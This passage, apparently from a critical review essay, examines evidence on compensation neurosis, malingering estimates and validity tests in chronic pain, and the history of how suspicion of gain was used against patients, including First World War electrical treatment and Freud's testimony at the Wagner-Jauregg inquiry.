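| Van Egmond and Kummeling | Only an expectation | Weak support | Weak support | No support |

The last column contains no supporting evidence because none of these comparisons can show whether a patient intended to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues' 2025 study of benefits and implausible symptoms is more relevant to that question.

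### "Cured by a verdict"

Doctors who believed in compensation neurosis predicted that symptoms would fade once the case was over, because they thought the prospect of a payment kept the symptoms going. The neurologist Foster Kennedy wrote in 1946 that the condition was "kept alive by avarice, stimulated by lawyers, and cured by a verdict" (quoted in Hall and Hall, *Compensation Neurosis*, 2012).

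Ross (2018), in *Between Shell Shock and PTSD?*, describes figures that Henry Miller, another neurologist, presented in 1961. Miller drew on about 4,000 people he had examined for compensation claims over 12 years. In a series of 200 claimants with head injuries, he judged that 47 had "gross and unequivocally neurotic complaints". Such complaints were more common after lighter injuries. Nervous symptoms affected 31 percent of patients without a skull fracture, compared with 8 percent (two of 25) of those with a compound fracture.

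Miller then followed up 50 claimants whose nervous symptoms had been disabling before settlement. He found 41 of 45 back at work. According to Harris, Miller reported that only two of the 50 still had the neurosis two years after settlement.

Miller's follow-up is weak evidence because he never explained how he chose the 50 people. If he followed up those who were easiest to find, he may have missed people who had lost their jobs and moved away. He also had no comparison group of people whose claims were still open, many of whom might have recovered over the same two years. The pattern in his head injury series is also weak evidence, because all 200 people were claimants, and people with minor injuries are more likely to claim if their symptoms last.

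Studies of more clearly defined groups did not confirm the prediction. *Compensation Neurosis Revisited* (Mendelson, 1995) reports a follow-up of 760 people who had sued over injuries. It traced 264 who were not working when their cases ended, and 198 of them (75 percent) were still not working an average of 23 months later. If Kennedy had been right, most of them would have been back at work by then. Harris also found no good evidence in other follow-ups that a settlement cures people.

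Employment is only a rough guide to health. After years away, a claimant may have no job to return to, or may have received enough money to stop working. The 66 people who went back may have been waiting for their money, recovering slowly, or avoiding work until it could no longer damage their case. Mendelson's figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a verdict generally cures claimants, but they don't measure how many people still had symptoms.

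Harris argues that continued illness after a settlement doesn't rule out compensation as a cause. A claim might help to cause an illness that outlasts it, just as lung cancer can persist after a smoker quits. He is right about the logic, but his argument removes the best test of compensation neurosis. If recovery after a settlement supports the theory and continued illness doesn't count against it, the theory has the same weakness as Freud's interpretation of Dora.

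Hall and Hall think psychiatrists gave up the diagnosis of compensation neurosis too quickly. They say that rejecting it because some patients stay ill after settlement is a "straw-man argument". They define the condition as exaggeration that comes from the stress of seeking compensation, and they consider inner motives at least as important as money. A claimant may have to repeat his story to sceptical examiners for years. If he improves, he could lose the payment, and people may wonder whether he was ever hurt. Hall and Hall cite a study by Woodyard, who found that claimants' frequent visits to their family doctors often dropped sharply soon after the final medico-legal report. The claimants might have felt better, or they might only have stopped needing a record of their symptoms.

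Their version is more plausible than Kennedy's, and it has different practical consequences. If the stress of proving a claim makes people worse, an insurer could help by settling sooner and ordering fewer examinations, while greater suspicion would add to the stress.

*Chronic pain, compensation and clinical knowledge* finds no support for a specific psychiatric disorder related to compensation, but concludes that the level of benefits markedly influences how often people complain of chronic pain and how long it keeps them off work. *Accident Neurosis Revisited* (Mayou, 1996) also treats compensation as one of many social influences on recovery, but notes that few studies had set out to examine its role.

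Doctors also applied the label "litigation neurosis", another name for compensation neurosis, to people who were not making claims. Allaz, Vannotti and colleagues (1998), in *Use of the Label "Litigation Neurosis" in Patients with Somatoform Pain Disorder*, studied 74 patients at a Geneva pain clinic whose pain had no adequate physical explanation. The referring doctors had applied the label to 11 of the 32 patients who were seeking disability benefits (34 percent) and 11 of the 42 who were not (26 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

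The labelled patients rated their pain about the same as the others. They had less education, were more often foreign, and were about twice as likely to have major depression. Almost a third said nobody had explained their pain to them, compared with 2 percent of the others. Allaz and her colleagues suspect that doctors used the label when they found a patient difficult to deal with. Half of the patients labelled with litigation neurosis were not seeking disability benefits.

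## Can deliberate exaggeration be detected?

To call someone a malingerer, an assessor has to establish intent, which the studies of benefits could not do. Talking to the patient is probably not enough. Hayes, Craig and Wing (2002) wrote in *Diagnostic judgment* that no research had shown that psychiatrists or psychologists could detect malingering in an interview. They also pointed out that people contradict themselves for innocent reasons, such as tiredness, carelessness or the effects of drugs.

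Assessors use physical signs, questionnaires and tests to detect deliberate exaggeration. It is hard to find out how well these work, because few malingerers confess and researchers have no other sure way of identifying them. For the same reason, nobody knows how common malingering is.

### Estimates from 1 to 50 percent

Published rates of malingering in chronic pain range from about 1 to 50 percent. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers sampled and what they counted.

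In 1999 Fishbain and his colleagues reviewed 68 publications on pain and malingering, or on related behaviour such as holding back in a strength test. Estimates of malingering ranged from 1.25 to 10.4 percent of chronic pain patients, but the reviewers considered the studies too poor for these figures to be reliable. Their review therefore doesn't support quoting "up to 10 percent" as the true rate.

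Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues (2002), in *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration*, surveyed American neuropsychologists, who test memory and thinking, about the 33,531 cases they had seen in a year. The neuropsychologists judged that 31 percent of chronic pain claims probably involved malingering. Their estimate for medical cases, which made up two thirds of the total, was 8 percent, even counting symptom exaggeration.

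The 31 percent summarizes neuropsychologists' opinions, which often had little to do with pain. Across all conditions, the most common reason for suspicion, reported in 65 percent of cases, was that a person's memory or thinking seemed more impaired than the condition would explain. The rates also varied with each neuropsychologist's mix of plaintiff and defence referrals.

In 2009 Greve and his colleagues put the rate of malingering at 20 to 50 percent in a sample of 508 patients with chronic pain. According to Rheum-Live's *predicting positive and negative symptom exaggeration in chronic pain patients*, these patients had injuries for which they might receive compensation. Chance can't explain such a wide range within one sample, so most of it presumably comes from how strictly one defines malingering.

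| Estimate | Whose cases | What counted as malingering | Rate in chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbain's review | Pain patients in various earlier studies | Each study's own definition | 1.25 to 10.4% |
| Mittenberg and colleagues | Claims that neuropsychologists assessed | The neuropsychologist's impression | 31% |
| Greve's study | Patients with injuries that might bring compensation | Formal criteria, based largely on tests | 20 to 50% |

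None of these rates simply applies to the warehouse worker. When he first sees his family doctor about his back, he has little in common with Greve's sample. He might belong in it two years later, if his claim is in dispute and somebody sends him for psychological testing, which rarely happens to patients whom no one doubts.

### Groans, Waddell signs and weak grips

Researchers have not found a reliable link between deliberate deception and moaning, sighing or bracing, though these can look theatrical. *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* cites the suggestion that such behaviour may be a learned habit of the kind Fordyce described.

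Waddell signs are eight physical findings, in five groups, that do not fit the usual pattern of a back injury. For example, the patient reports back pain when a doctor presses lightly on the top of the head, which should hardly affect the lower back. The surgeon Gordon Waddell and his colleagues described the signs in 1980, and some doctors came to treat them as evidence of secondary gain or malingering.

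In 2004, Fishbain's group reviewed 16 studies of whether these signs are linked to secondary gain or malingering. The studies used various indirect measures: whether patients with the signs were more likely to have a compensation claim, whether they gave suspect answers on a personality questionnaire, whether doctors thought they were exaggerating, and whether the signs improved with treatment. Three quarters of the studies found no association. The signs tended to improve with treatment, whereas someone feigning them to support an open claim would have a reason to keep showing them.

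Hayes and colleagues report that some patients who receive or expect compensation show more of these signs than other patients. But those patients may also be in more pain or distress.

Grip tests rest on the reasonable idea that someone who squeezes a measuring device as hard as possible three times should get similar results. Someone who holds back has to guess how hard to squeeze each time, so their results should vary more. Assessors express the variation as a percentage of the average. Squeezes of 29, 30 and 31 kilograms vary by about 3 percent, and squeezes of 10, 12 and 15 kilograms by about 20 percent.

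Poole (2009), in *Illness deception and work*, found that grip strength varied by 17 to 38 percent in six patients simulating a weak grip. In nine out of ten patients with rheumatoid arthritis, it varied by less than about 15 percent. The gap is clear, but six people are too few to show how many malingerers the test would miss, and some of the other arthritis patients may vary as much as the simulators.

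Fishbain's 1999 review concluded that neither grip strength nor the variation between repeated attempts reliably separates a person's best effort from a feigned one. The only method it found promising was isokinetic testing, in which a machine keeps the speed of a movement constant while measuring its force. Even an accurate measure of effort would not establish the motive, because someone whose hand hurts may stop squeezing well before reaching full strength.

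### Implausible answers

Questionnaires for detecting exaggeration mostly look for people who report too many symptoms, but severely ill people report many symptoms too. The Personal Problems Questionnaire also asks about symptoms that should rarely occur, such as hearing that changes when the person feels low. Smith, Monaci and van den Broek, who had helped to develop it, gave it to patients at a British pain clinic and a pain management programme and published the results for 75 of them in 2025.

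The questionnaire has three validity scales of 12 questions each, with one point for "sometimes" and two for "often". For patients with at least school qualifications, 5 points out of 24 counted as "likely noncredible", so five answers of "sometimes" were enough. Many patients crossed the threshold:

| Type of complaint | All patients | With benefits or a lawsuit | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
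| Cognitive | 14 of 73 (19.2%) | 32% | 11% |
| Emotional | 24 of 72 (33.3%) | 48% | 24% |
| Physical | 26 of 73 (35.6%) | 44% | 30% |

(The abstract also gives 35.6 percent for physical complaints, but one sentence in the results attaches that figure to emotional complaints. The counts show that the sentence is a slip.)

Patients receiving benefits or involved in a lawsuit gave more implausible answers on all three measures, though the difference for physical complaints could easily be due to chance. The other two differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the pain.

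The study can't establish whether benefits have an effect, because only 28 patients had benefits or a lawsuit, and hardly any were in litigation. After the adjustment, the odds of giving implausible cognitive answers were still 2.8 times as high for these 28 patients as for the others, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 11.6, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

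The adjustment for pain is also debatable, because patients rated their own pain. Adjusting makes sense if benefits go to people in worse pain. But someone who exaggerates to keep a benefit will probably exaggerate their pain too, and the adjustment would then hide part of the effect.

Pain had a clearer link with implausible answers than benefits did. Each extra point on a 12-point scale of pain distress was associated with 26 percent higher odds of implausible emotional answers and 34 percent higher odds of implausible cognitive answers. Smith and colleagues warn that nobody has yet established how well the questionnaire works in chronic pain, and that implausible answers may not be intentional. For example, a depressed patient who has slept badly for months may sincerely answer "sometimes" to an odd question about hearing.

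Different tests also identify different people. Of the 26 patients with implausible physical complaints, only five failed a memory-based validity test. An assessor using only the memory test would have found the other 21 credible.

### Failing an easy memory test

Some assessors give memory tests to people whose main complaint is pain. In the test Smith's team used, the patient sees ten pairs of common words twice, then must recognize the words immediately and again ten minutes later. The task is easier than it looks, and assessors count a score below 85 percent as a sign of poor effort.

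Patients in routine care fail performance validity tests fairly often. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies covering 6,484 patients referred for routine clinical assessment, excluding legal cases. On average, 16 percent failed. The rate was 33 percent in patients with functional seizures, 13 percent in multiple sclerosis, 11 percent in epilepsy and 6 percent in Parkinson's disease. The paper did not analyse chronic pain separately.

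Failure rates depended heavily on the test. About 25 percent of patients failed the Word Memory Test, compared with 9 percent for the Test of Memory Malingering. Failure rates also depended on illness and schooling. In one sample of people with schizophrenia and related disorders, 72 percent failed. In a Portuguese sample of older people with mild cognitive impairment, most of whom had less than six years of schooling, 67 percent failed. Roor and colleagues thought that both groups had probably failed for reasons other than poor effort, and left them out of their later analyses.

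Incentives may also raise the failure rate. In the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain, 10 percent failed, compared with 16 percent in the others. But those four studies had only 211 patients between them, and the confidence intervals of the two rates overlap.

A person can deliberately fail a memory test while in pain, or pass it while feigning pain. *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration* (Clarke, Craig and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failed test shows only how someone responded on that test.

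### What a failed test is worth

As with the signs of functional illness, the value of a failed test depends heavily on how common malingering is among the people who take it. Suppose 1,000 people take a hypothetical test that flags 60 percent of malingerers (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of honest patients (a specificity of 90 percent).

| | If 10% malinger | If 40% malinger |
|---|---|---|
| Malingerers flagged | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
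| Honest patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 60 of 600 |
| Everyone flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 80% |

The warehouse worker could get the same score in either group, so an assessor who starts with a high estimate of malingering will find the test more convincing. That estimate may come from similar tests.

Using more tests can help. If an assessor requires the same person to fail two such tests, and their errors are independent, the share of correct flags in the first column rises from 40 to 80 percent, but the pair misses 64 of the 100 malingerers. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a patient who is exhausted or very distressed may do badly on both. If a single failure is enough to flag someone, adding tests flags more honest patients. With five independent tests, about 41 percent of them would fail at least one.

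Roor and colleagues give a similar example, for a test with a sensitivity of 69 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. They calculate that among patients who fail the test, 43 percent of those without incentives and 57 percent of those with incentives performed invalidly. They use the two groups' failure rates, 10 and 16 percent, as the rates of invalid performance, as if everyone who failed had performed invalidly.

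But at a specificity of 90 percent, 10 percent of patients doing their best would still fail, so every failure among the patients without incentives could be a false alarm. A failure rate of 16 percent would mean that only about 10 percent of patients had performed invalidly, and a failed test would correctly indicate invalid performance about 44 percent of the time, not 57.

### When the incentive is part of the definition

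In 2005 Bianchini, Greve and Glynn published criteria for "malingered pain-related disability", which they adapted from criteria for feigned cognitive problems. Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, summarize how researchers applied them. The patient must have an external incentive and must also meet one of four conditions:

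- failing a validity test based on memory or repeating digits, and scoring high on a questionnaire scale for exaggeration
- doing suspiciously badly on both working memory and mental speed, and scoring high on such a scale
- failing a memory-based validity test, and doing suspiciously badly on both working memory and mental speed
- scoring significantly below chance on a memory-based validity test

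A score below chance is the most persuasive of the four conditions. Someone who guesses on 50 questions with two possible answers will get about 25 right, and has about a 3 percent chance of getting 18 or fewer. A much lower score suggests that the person knew the right answers and avoided them. But such scores are rare, and the other three conditions depend on less decisive results. None of the four conditions measures pain. According to Clarke and colleagues, grip tests, Waddell signs and the accounts of friends or relatives also count as evidence under the full criteria.

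The criteria require an incentive because the definition of malingering does, and this keeps the label off people who have nothing to gain. If the warehouse worker and a neighbour get identical scores but only the worker has a claim, only the worker can meet the criteria. Researchers who use these criteria will therefore always find that malingerers have incentives, and they can't cite this as evidence that incentives lead to malingering. Likewise, an assessor counts the worker's claim twice by using it to apply the criteria and then citing it as confirmation.

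When every patient in a sample has a claim, the incentive can't help distinguish honest patients from malingerers, so the distinction depends entirely on the tests. Some older criteria for head injury were also flawed because they treated disability itself as evidence of exaggeration. In one 1999 study, total disability in work or another major social role a year after a mild head injury was enough by itself for a patient to count as exaggerating.

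Researchers have since used the 2005 criteria to test other measures. *Detecting malingered pain-related disability with the pain catastrophizing scale* (2019) examined a questionnaire about how much people dwell on their pain and fear it. Of the patients whom the criteria classed as malingering, 47 percent had a very high score, compared with 7 percent of those with no sign of malingering. The comparison leaves out patients with ambiguous results, who are the hardest to judge. It also shows only that the questionnaire agrees with the criteria, and a frightened patient in severe pain could score high without exaggerating.

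### The dispute over independent examinations

In an independent medical evaluation, a clinician who does not treat the patient examines them at the request of a third party, such as an insurer or employer. Darzi and colleagues pooled 44 North American studies of these evaluations, covering 9,794 people, most of whom had a brain injury or chronic pain. They estimated that 35 percent exaggerated their symptoms, with rates in individual studies ranging from 17 to 67 percent.

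They recommend the term "symptom exaggeration" because the tests can't establish intent, although most of the studies used criteria written for malingering. The difference can have legal consequences. Mendelson and Mendelson (2004), in *Malingering pain in the medicolegal context*, explain that outside the armed forces the law treats malingering as fraud, which may lead to criminal charges.

The evidence doesn't support the review's conclusion that almost 50 percent of women and about a third of men may exaggerate, because Darzi and colleagues had no separate rates for women and men. They compared studies in which at least 40 percent of the participants were women, where the average rate was 47 percent, with studies that had fewer women, where it was 31 percent. They chose the 40 percent threshold after looking at a plot of the data.

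On average, women made up about 49 percent of participants in the first group of studies and 30 percent in the second. If sex alone explained the gap in exaggeration rates, roughly 90 percent of women and 6 percent of men would have to exaggerate. That is implausible, so the studies must have differed in other ways. None of the nine studies behind the 47 percent figure examined chronic pain, so the figure is not evidence about women with that condition in particular.

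Clarke and colleagues published a critique of the review in December 2025. They object that all 11 groups of chronic pain patients came from the same circle of researchers, who had also written the criteria, and that almost all the patients came from the records of one psychology practice in the south-eastern United States. Most had back pain after an injury and had been referred for expensive psychological testing, which few pain patients undergo.

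Clarke and colleagues' most serious factual charge is that the review counted some patients more than once. Darzi and colleagues state that none of the studies overlapped, but Clarke and colleagues quote two of the studies, with 612 and 328 patients, as each drawing on a series of 772 referrals between 1998 and 2003. The matching numbers and dates suggest that this was the same series, in which case at least 168 people must appear in both studies. The researchers in two of the studies also acknowledged that some of their patients had appeared in earlier ones.

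Some details of the critique are wrong or doubtful. It puts the number of pain patients at over 4,200, but the groups in the review add up to 4,125. It also says that reported malingering rose to over 80 percent by 2019, although no study in the review had a rate above 67 percent. The higher figure seems to come from the study of the catastrophizing questionnaire, in which 13.7 percent of patients showed no sign of malingering. That study used more than two groups, so the other 86.3 percent probably include many patients with ambiguous results. Finally, the critique cites Fishbain's 1999 review as evidence against isokinetic testing, the one method Fishbain's review found promising.

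Double counting makes an estimate look more certain than it is, but doesn't necessarily make it too high. The review found no significant difference in rates between chronic pain and brain injury, so dropping the pain studies might not change the average much. Studies elsewhere have found high rates too, including 28 to 34 percent in Swiss medico-legal assessments. The critique doesn't show that exaggeration is rare in these settings.

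Evidence that a patient is exaggerating does not show that the exaggeration is deliberate. Clarke and colleagues accept that some patients exaggerate and a few malinger, but argue that people may also overstate their pain because they expect disbelief. For *Perceptions of the Independent Medicolegal Examination*, Assis, Chaize and Fitzcharles interviewed ten pain patients who were about to have such an examination. One said that the insurer was paying the expert, "so he'll make me go back to work". A patient who expects the expert to side with the insurer may describe the worst day of the month and still be unable to work.

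Darzi's group does not appear to have published a reply, but the two sides agree on the main weakness. Darzi and colleagues rated the evidence as low in certainty and found that nobody had properly validated any of the sets of criteria. They suggest testing the criteria on volunteers, some of whom would exaggerate on purpose. This could show whether the criteria catch people who are acting, but it would be less informative about false alarms unless the honest volunteers included people with severe pain and a claim at stake.

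## How suspicion of gain was used against patients

Doctors accused patients of feigning illness long before validity tests existed. They did so on a huge scale in the First World War, when the patients were soldiers who stood to gain by getting away from the front, and the doctors worked for armies that needed the men back.

### Escape from the front

Soldiers came out of the trenches trembling, mute, deaf or blind, often with no wound to explain it. Ruppricht (2015) estimates that Germany had around 200,000 such cases, though patchy records and disputed diagnoses make any figure rough. Germans called the men *Kriegszitterer*, "war tremblers", and the British called the condition shell shock.

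A soldier who could not stop shaking could not aim a rifle, so he left the front and may have survived as a result. Few illnesses have brought a larger secondary gain. But a soldier who lost a foot also left the front, so the gain could not be used to tell which symptoms came from a wish to escape.

German psychiatrists argued throughout the First World War about what made some soldiers tremble. Hermann Oppenheim, who treated these "war tremblers" at a military hospital in Berlin, thought that violent emotional shocks had disturbed how their brains worked. According to *Gustav Nikolaus Specht (1860–1940)*, most of his colleagues instead blamed weakness of will and favoured strict discipline so that the men could return to the front quickly. The two sides clashed at a neurologists' meeting in Munich in 1916.

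Some people took the fact that most soldiers stayed well as evidence that those who broke down were weak-willed. The University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* translates a wartime medical text which remarks that shells had burst beside German soldiers a hundred thousand times, yet only a small percentage "flees into the illness". That shows that men differ in how much they can bear, but not that those who broke down wanted to. When one soldier in a wet trench caught pneumonia and his comrades didn't, it didn't mean he wanted to be ill.

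In Paris, Professor Laignel-Lavastine, who ran a military centre for nervous disorders, looked for four classes of symptoms, one of which he called "illegitimate". *Diagnosis and Treatment of War Neuroses* (1918) lists exaggeration, simulation and "reclamation" in this class. "Reclamation" apparently meant a soldier's claims against the government he had served, so asking for compensation could count as a suspicious sign in itself. But Laignel-Lavastine set a high standard of proof. He wanted the doctor to catch the man "redhanded in insincerity", because he thought people should not presume to judge one another's intentions.

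### Making illness worse than war

The best-known painful treatment came from the German psychiatrist Fritz Kaufmann, who described it in 1916. The doctor first assured the soldier that the treatment would cure him. He then ran a strong, deliberately painful electric current through the affected part of the body for several minutes at a time, shouted military orders to move it, and kept going until the symptom disappeared, if possible in a single session. The German National Library's *War neurotics and military psychiatry* quotes Ferdinand Kehrer, another German psychiatrist, who wrote in 1917 that the historical moment was too grave for "pseudo-moral concerns" to decide the choice of treatment.

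French doctors used pain too, though not always to remove a gain. Wolfsohn (1918), in *Nervous Functional Diseases Due to the War*, summarizes the observations of a Swiss doctor, Schnyder, who had toured military centres in Lyon and Paris. Schnyder was impressed by a doctor, Sollier, who vigorously moved soldiers' paralysed or contracted limbs to cause pain. Sollier believed this would rouse inhibited centres in the brain. Many of the soldiers objected.

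Other doctors reported good results without hurting anyone. The British doctor M. D. Eder thought that war shock was hysteria in healthy people under extreme strain, and he preferred to treat it with hypnotic suggestion. According to a review of his *War Shock. The Psychoneuroses in War Psychology and Treatment* (1919), he cured 91.5 percent of what he counted as true cases, and most patients were well in less than two weeks. Eder judged his own results and had no comparison group, so his figures can't show that hypnosis worked better than electricity. But they weaken the argument that doctors had no alternative to painful treatment.

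### Freud at the Wagner-Jauregg inquiry

After the war, critics accused Julius Wagner-Jauregg, the director of psychiatry at the Vienna General Hospital, of using electrical treatment as torture. The Austrian War Ministry appointed a commission in 1920 to investigate, and Freud gave it an expert opinion, first in a written memorandum and then in person. *Freud on the First World War (Part 2)* (Koteska, 2020) quotes from both.

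In the memorandum, Freud argued that a healthy soldier with a strong, conscious wish to leave the army would have deserted or pretended to be ill. But he thought that "only the smallest portion" of war neurotics were malingerers. In his view, the others were unaware of their wish to leave because ambition, patriotism, the habit of obedience and the example of other men suppressed it until it overwhelmed them and made them ill.

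Freud then explained why painful electrical treatment could work. The soldier had fled into illness to escape an intolerable situation in the war. If doctors made the illness more intolerable than the front, he would flee back into health, "that is to say, into fitness for active service".

In the passages Koteska quotes, Freud writes that the soldiers were not lying, though she concludes that he was accusing them of it. His distinction between neurotics and malingerers did little to help the men. A treatment that takes away the gain should work whether or not the soldier knows he wants that gain. A man with a damaged brain might also say he felt better if the treatment hurt enough. Recovery with electrical treatment therefore couldn't show that a wish to escape had caused the illness, or whether the wish was conscious.

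Freud criticized the army's use of medicine more than he criticized Wagner-Jauregg. In his *Memorandum on the Electrical Treatment of War Neurotics* (1920, published in English in 1956), he objected that the treatment put fitness for service ahead of recovery, a purpose foreign to medicine. He wrote that doctors in German hospitals had raised the current to an unbearable strength, and that patients had died during treatment or killed themselves because of it. He also thought the early successes did not last, since a man back under fire feared the shells more than the current. Ruppricht quotes his remark that the doctors had acted as "machine guns behind the front", driving back men trying to flee.

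But Freud did not condemn milder forms of painful electrical treatment, and he was convinced that Wagner-Jauregg had not let the treatment become cruel. The commission cleared Wagner-Jauregg.

One of Wagner-Jauregg's former patients had testified that the treatment harmed him. In the transcript that Koteska quotes, Wagner-Jauregg says that he used "disciplinary treatment" instead of persuading the man that he was not ill. Freud answered that the treatment had failed and had only led the patient to misunderstand the doctor's intentions. He thought that psychoanalysis would have been the right choice. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz later accused Freud of using the inquiry to glorify his own discipline, and the exchange gives some support to that charge. Neither doctor seems to have considered that the patient might have correctly understood that the treatment was meant to discipline him.

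Emil Kraepelin, one of the most influential psychiatrists of the time, complained in his memoirs that doctors diagnosed war neurosis too liberally, and that the resulting pensions and public sympathy prolonged the men's distress. He may have been right about some of the men. But his complaint implies that they stayed ill when there was no longer a front to escape from, which fits poorly with the theory that they were ill in order to escape. People could still suspect the men of illness for gain because the pension had replaced safety as the supposed gain.

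### Whom the label serves

By the 1990s, a patient suspected of secondary gain was more likely to be an injured worker or driver than a soldier. In *Secondary gain concept*, Fishbain (1994) criticized the abuse of the term in medical practice. The journal also printed responses by two other pain specialists, Gallagher and King, so the dispute was among clinicians who treated such patients. Fishbain later warned that wrongly diagnosing a conversion disorder can have "disastrous medicolegal consequences". For example, if the warehouse worker's scan misses a damaged disc and a psychiatrist reports that his pain is psychological, he could lose both his claim and his treatment.

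*A fatal case of secondary gain; a cautionary tale* (Freeman and Centeno, 2008) describes a 32-year-old man with obvious signs of a recent spinal cord injury in his neck. More than ten clinicians evaluated him over eight months before anyone referred him for a neck MRI. Surgeons then relieved the pressure on the cord, but he still had pain from the damage, and he eventually died of an overdose of narcotic painkillers.

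Freeman and Centeno consider what the clinicians stood to gain. The chiropractors who treated the man had a business model that relied on repeated treatment. The doctor who examined him for an insurer may have wanted more work from that insurer. Freeman and Centeno argue that it is reasonable to examine the motives of clinicians who allege secondary gain in such evaluations.

Suspicion may account for only part of the delay, however, because a chiropractor who profits from treating a patient repeatedly has a reason to overlook a serious injury but no particular reason to disbelieve him. An earlier operation might have spared the man some of the pain he was trying to treat when he died, though a single case can't establish that.

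### Twenty-one patients, twenty-one malingerers

In a 2017 report, Swiergosz and colleagues advised doctors to suspect malingering when there is secondary gain and objective findings do not support the symptoms. They applied this rule to 21 patients diagnosed with reflex sympathetic dystrophy, now called complex regional pain syndrome, in which severe pain persists in a limb after an injury, often with swelling, stiffness and skin changes. Morton Kasdan, a co-author, had examined the patients between 1979 and 1995. Fourteen had workers' compensation claims and seven were suing someone. Swiergosz and colleagues concluded that all 21 were malingering.

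This result doesn't show how common malingering is among people with the diagnosis, because the authors chose patients whose findings did not fit the anatomy and who were seeking money, and they had no comparison group. They reasoned that if a hand had really been out of use for a year or more, the muscles should have wasted and the bones should have lost mineral. In each case, Kasdan did not find these changes, the nerve tests were normal where the report mentions them, and the patient stood to gain money, so the authors inferred that the patient was feigning.

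The paper describes three of the 21 cases, of which the first is the strongest. An electric motor had rolled onto a 23-year-old man's right hand and forearm at work, causing swelling and abrasions but no fracture. Fifteen months later he held the hand in a tight fist against his body and said he couldn't use it. But he was suntanned under that arm, and the nails on both hands looked chewed. He said he couldn't get his right hand to his mouth and picked its nails off with his left. He also said the hand was too tender to touch, but touching it during the examination did not cause the expected pain. His former employer hired a private investigator, who filmed him repeatedly casting a fishing rod with that hand.

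The film is good evidence because it contradicts a specific claim the man had made. The other details are weaker. His wife told the examiner that the hand opened while he slept, which the authors seem to count against him. But an involuntary spasm can also relax during sleep, and it would be odd for her to volunteer this if the couple were deceiving the examiner together.

In the second case, a 35-year-old man had surgery to repair a nerve and two tendons in his left index finger, which he had cut on glass. He said he had tried to go back to work while in a cast, but was told to stay away until he could use both hands and manage without painkillers. Thirty months after the injury, he reported burning pain and would not try to move his fingers. The authors mention no surveillance or lie. They also don't discuss his account of trying to return to work, which, if true, would count against the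 idea that he wanted to avoid work.

The third patient was a woman of 30 whose hand had been caught in a machine that somebody started while she was repairing it. The emergency department documented no injury. She later said that her fingers were stuck in a clenched position, and she denied any earlier hand injuries, although her records listed nine. That discrepancy is a good reason to check the rest of her account against other evidence, but it doesn't show that she could open her hand.

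The findings differ a great deal in what they can prove:

| Finding | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No muscle wasting or loss of bone mineral | Complete disuse of the hand for many months | An involuntary posture that relaxes at times |
| Normal nerve tests | Damage to the nerves that the tests measure | Pain without such damage |
| A clenched hand | Complex regional pain syndrome, in the authors' view | Another disorder that causes a clenched hand |
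| A false statement about earlier injuries | The patient's reliability | Whether the present symptom is real |
| Film of the patient using the hand | The claim that the hand is useless | Very little, if the claim was clear and the film is from the same period |
| A compensation claim | Nothing | Whether the patient acted on the incentive |

The authors themselves describe another disorder that fits much of this evidence. In clenched fist syndrome, the hand closes tightly after a minor injury or operation, with no anatomical damage to explain it. They say these patients may have a psychological illness and may not be after money, and that doctors can treat them with physical therapy, splints and psychotherapy. They insist that doctors should rule the condition out, but don't explain how they ruled it out in the two patients with clenched hands.

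Inconsistent findings can show that a diagnosis of complex regional pain syndrome is wrong. Establishing intent as well would have required a record of exactly what each patient claimed to be unable to do and dated evidence of that patient doing it. It would also have required looking for positive signs of a functional disorder and asking the patient to explain the contradiction. Only the first of the three cases comes close to meeting these requirements.

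Swiergosz and colleagues have good reason to worry about doctors believing patients too readily. The man with the fishing rod had been given three kinds of nerve block and an implanted spinal stimulator for a disease he probably didn't have. Patients can also become dependent on narcotics when nothing else works. Swiergosz and colleagues accept that the opposite mistake is dangerous too, since a doctor who fears deception may give inappropriate care. But a doctor can stop unnecessary procedures by withdrawing the wrong diagnosis, without deciding whether the patient is a fraud.

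### What clinicians tell interviewers

Most suspicion of gain never appears in a journal article or court record. Researchers have found some of it by interviewing clinicians, but interviews are a poor way to learn how common it is.

For *Management of chronic non-cancer pain by primary care physicians*, a medical student interviewed ten doctors in German-speaking Switzerland between October 2019 and March 2020, out of twenty she had contacted. "A few" of the ten suspected that some patients had a secondary gain. The report gives no exact number and quotes only one of them, who thought a pension could give patients a reason to stay in pain. Another doctor didn't mention money but said that people who "absolutely want to work again" usually get fit and don't have chronic pain. This puts much of the blame for lasting pain on the patient's attitude.

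Other doctors in the study saw the problem from the patient's side. One said it was extremely difficult to reorganize the work of builders, farmers and warehouse workers in a way that spared their backs and let them keep their jobs. A patient in that position may look unmotivated when he has no suitable work to go back to. The researchers advise caution with the concept of secondary gain because it wrongly implies a conscious process. They also suggest that doubts about patients' willingness to recover probably affected the doctors' commitment, but they did not measure this.

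*Reluctant to Assess Pain* (Lee, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 professionals who treated children with juvenile arthritis, an inflammatory joint disease. They were eight rheumatologists, a paediatrician, three nurses and nine physical or occupational therapists. Some questioned children's reports of pain because a family might receive disability benefits or a child might get more attention. The paper doesn't say how many held this view, and the two people it quotes on it were both occupational therapists.

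The children in the study had a recognized disease that doctors can often confirm by examination. A diagnosis evidently doesn't protect a patient from suspicion if the pain seems greater than the disease would explain. Two nurses described colleagues smiling, raising their eyebrows or rolling their eyes at patients with chronic pain.

But suspicion of gain was only one of several reasons for dismissing the pain, and probably not the main one. Most of the professionals believed that arthritis pain should rise and fall with the inflammation, although research has found that children can still hurt when the disease is under control. Many had little or no training in assessing pain. Some feared that asking about it would make it worse. One rheumatologist said that some colleagues avoided the subject because they didn't want "to get stuck with having to deal with it".

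### Who attracts suspicion

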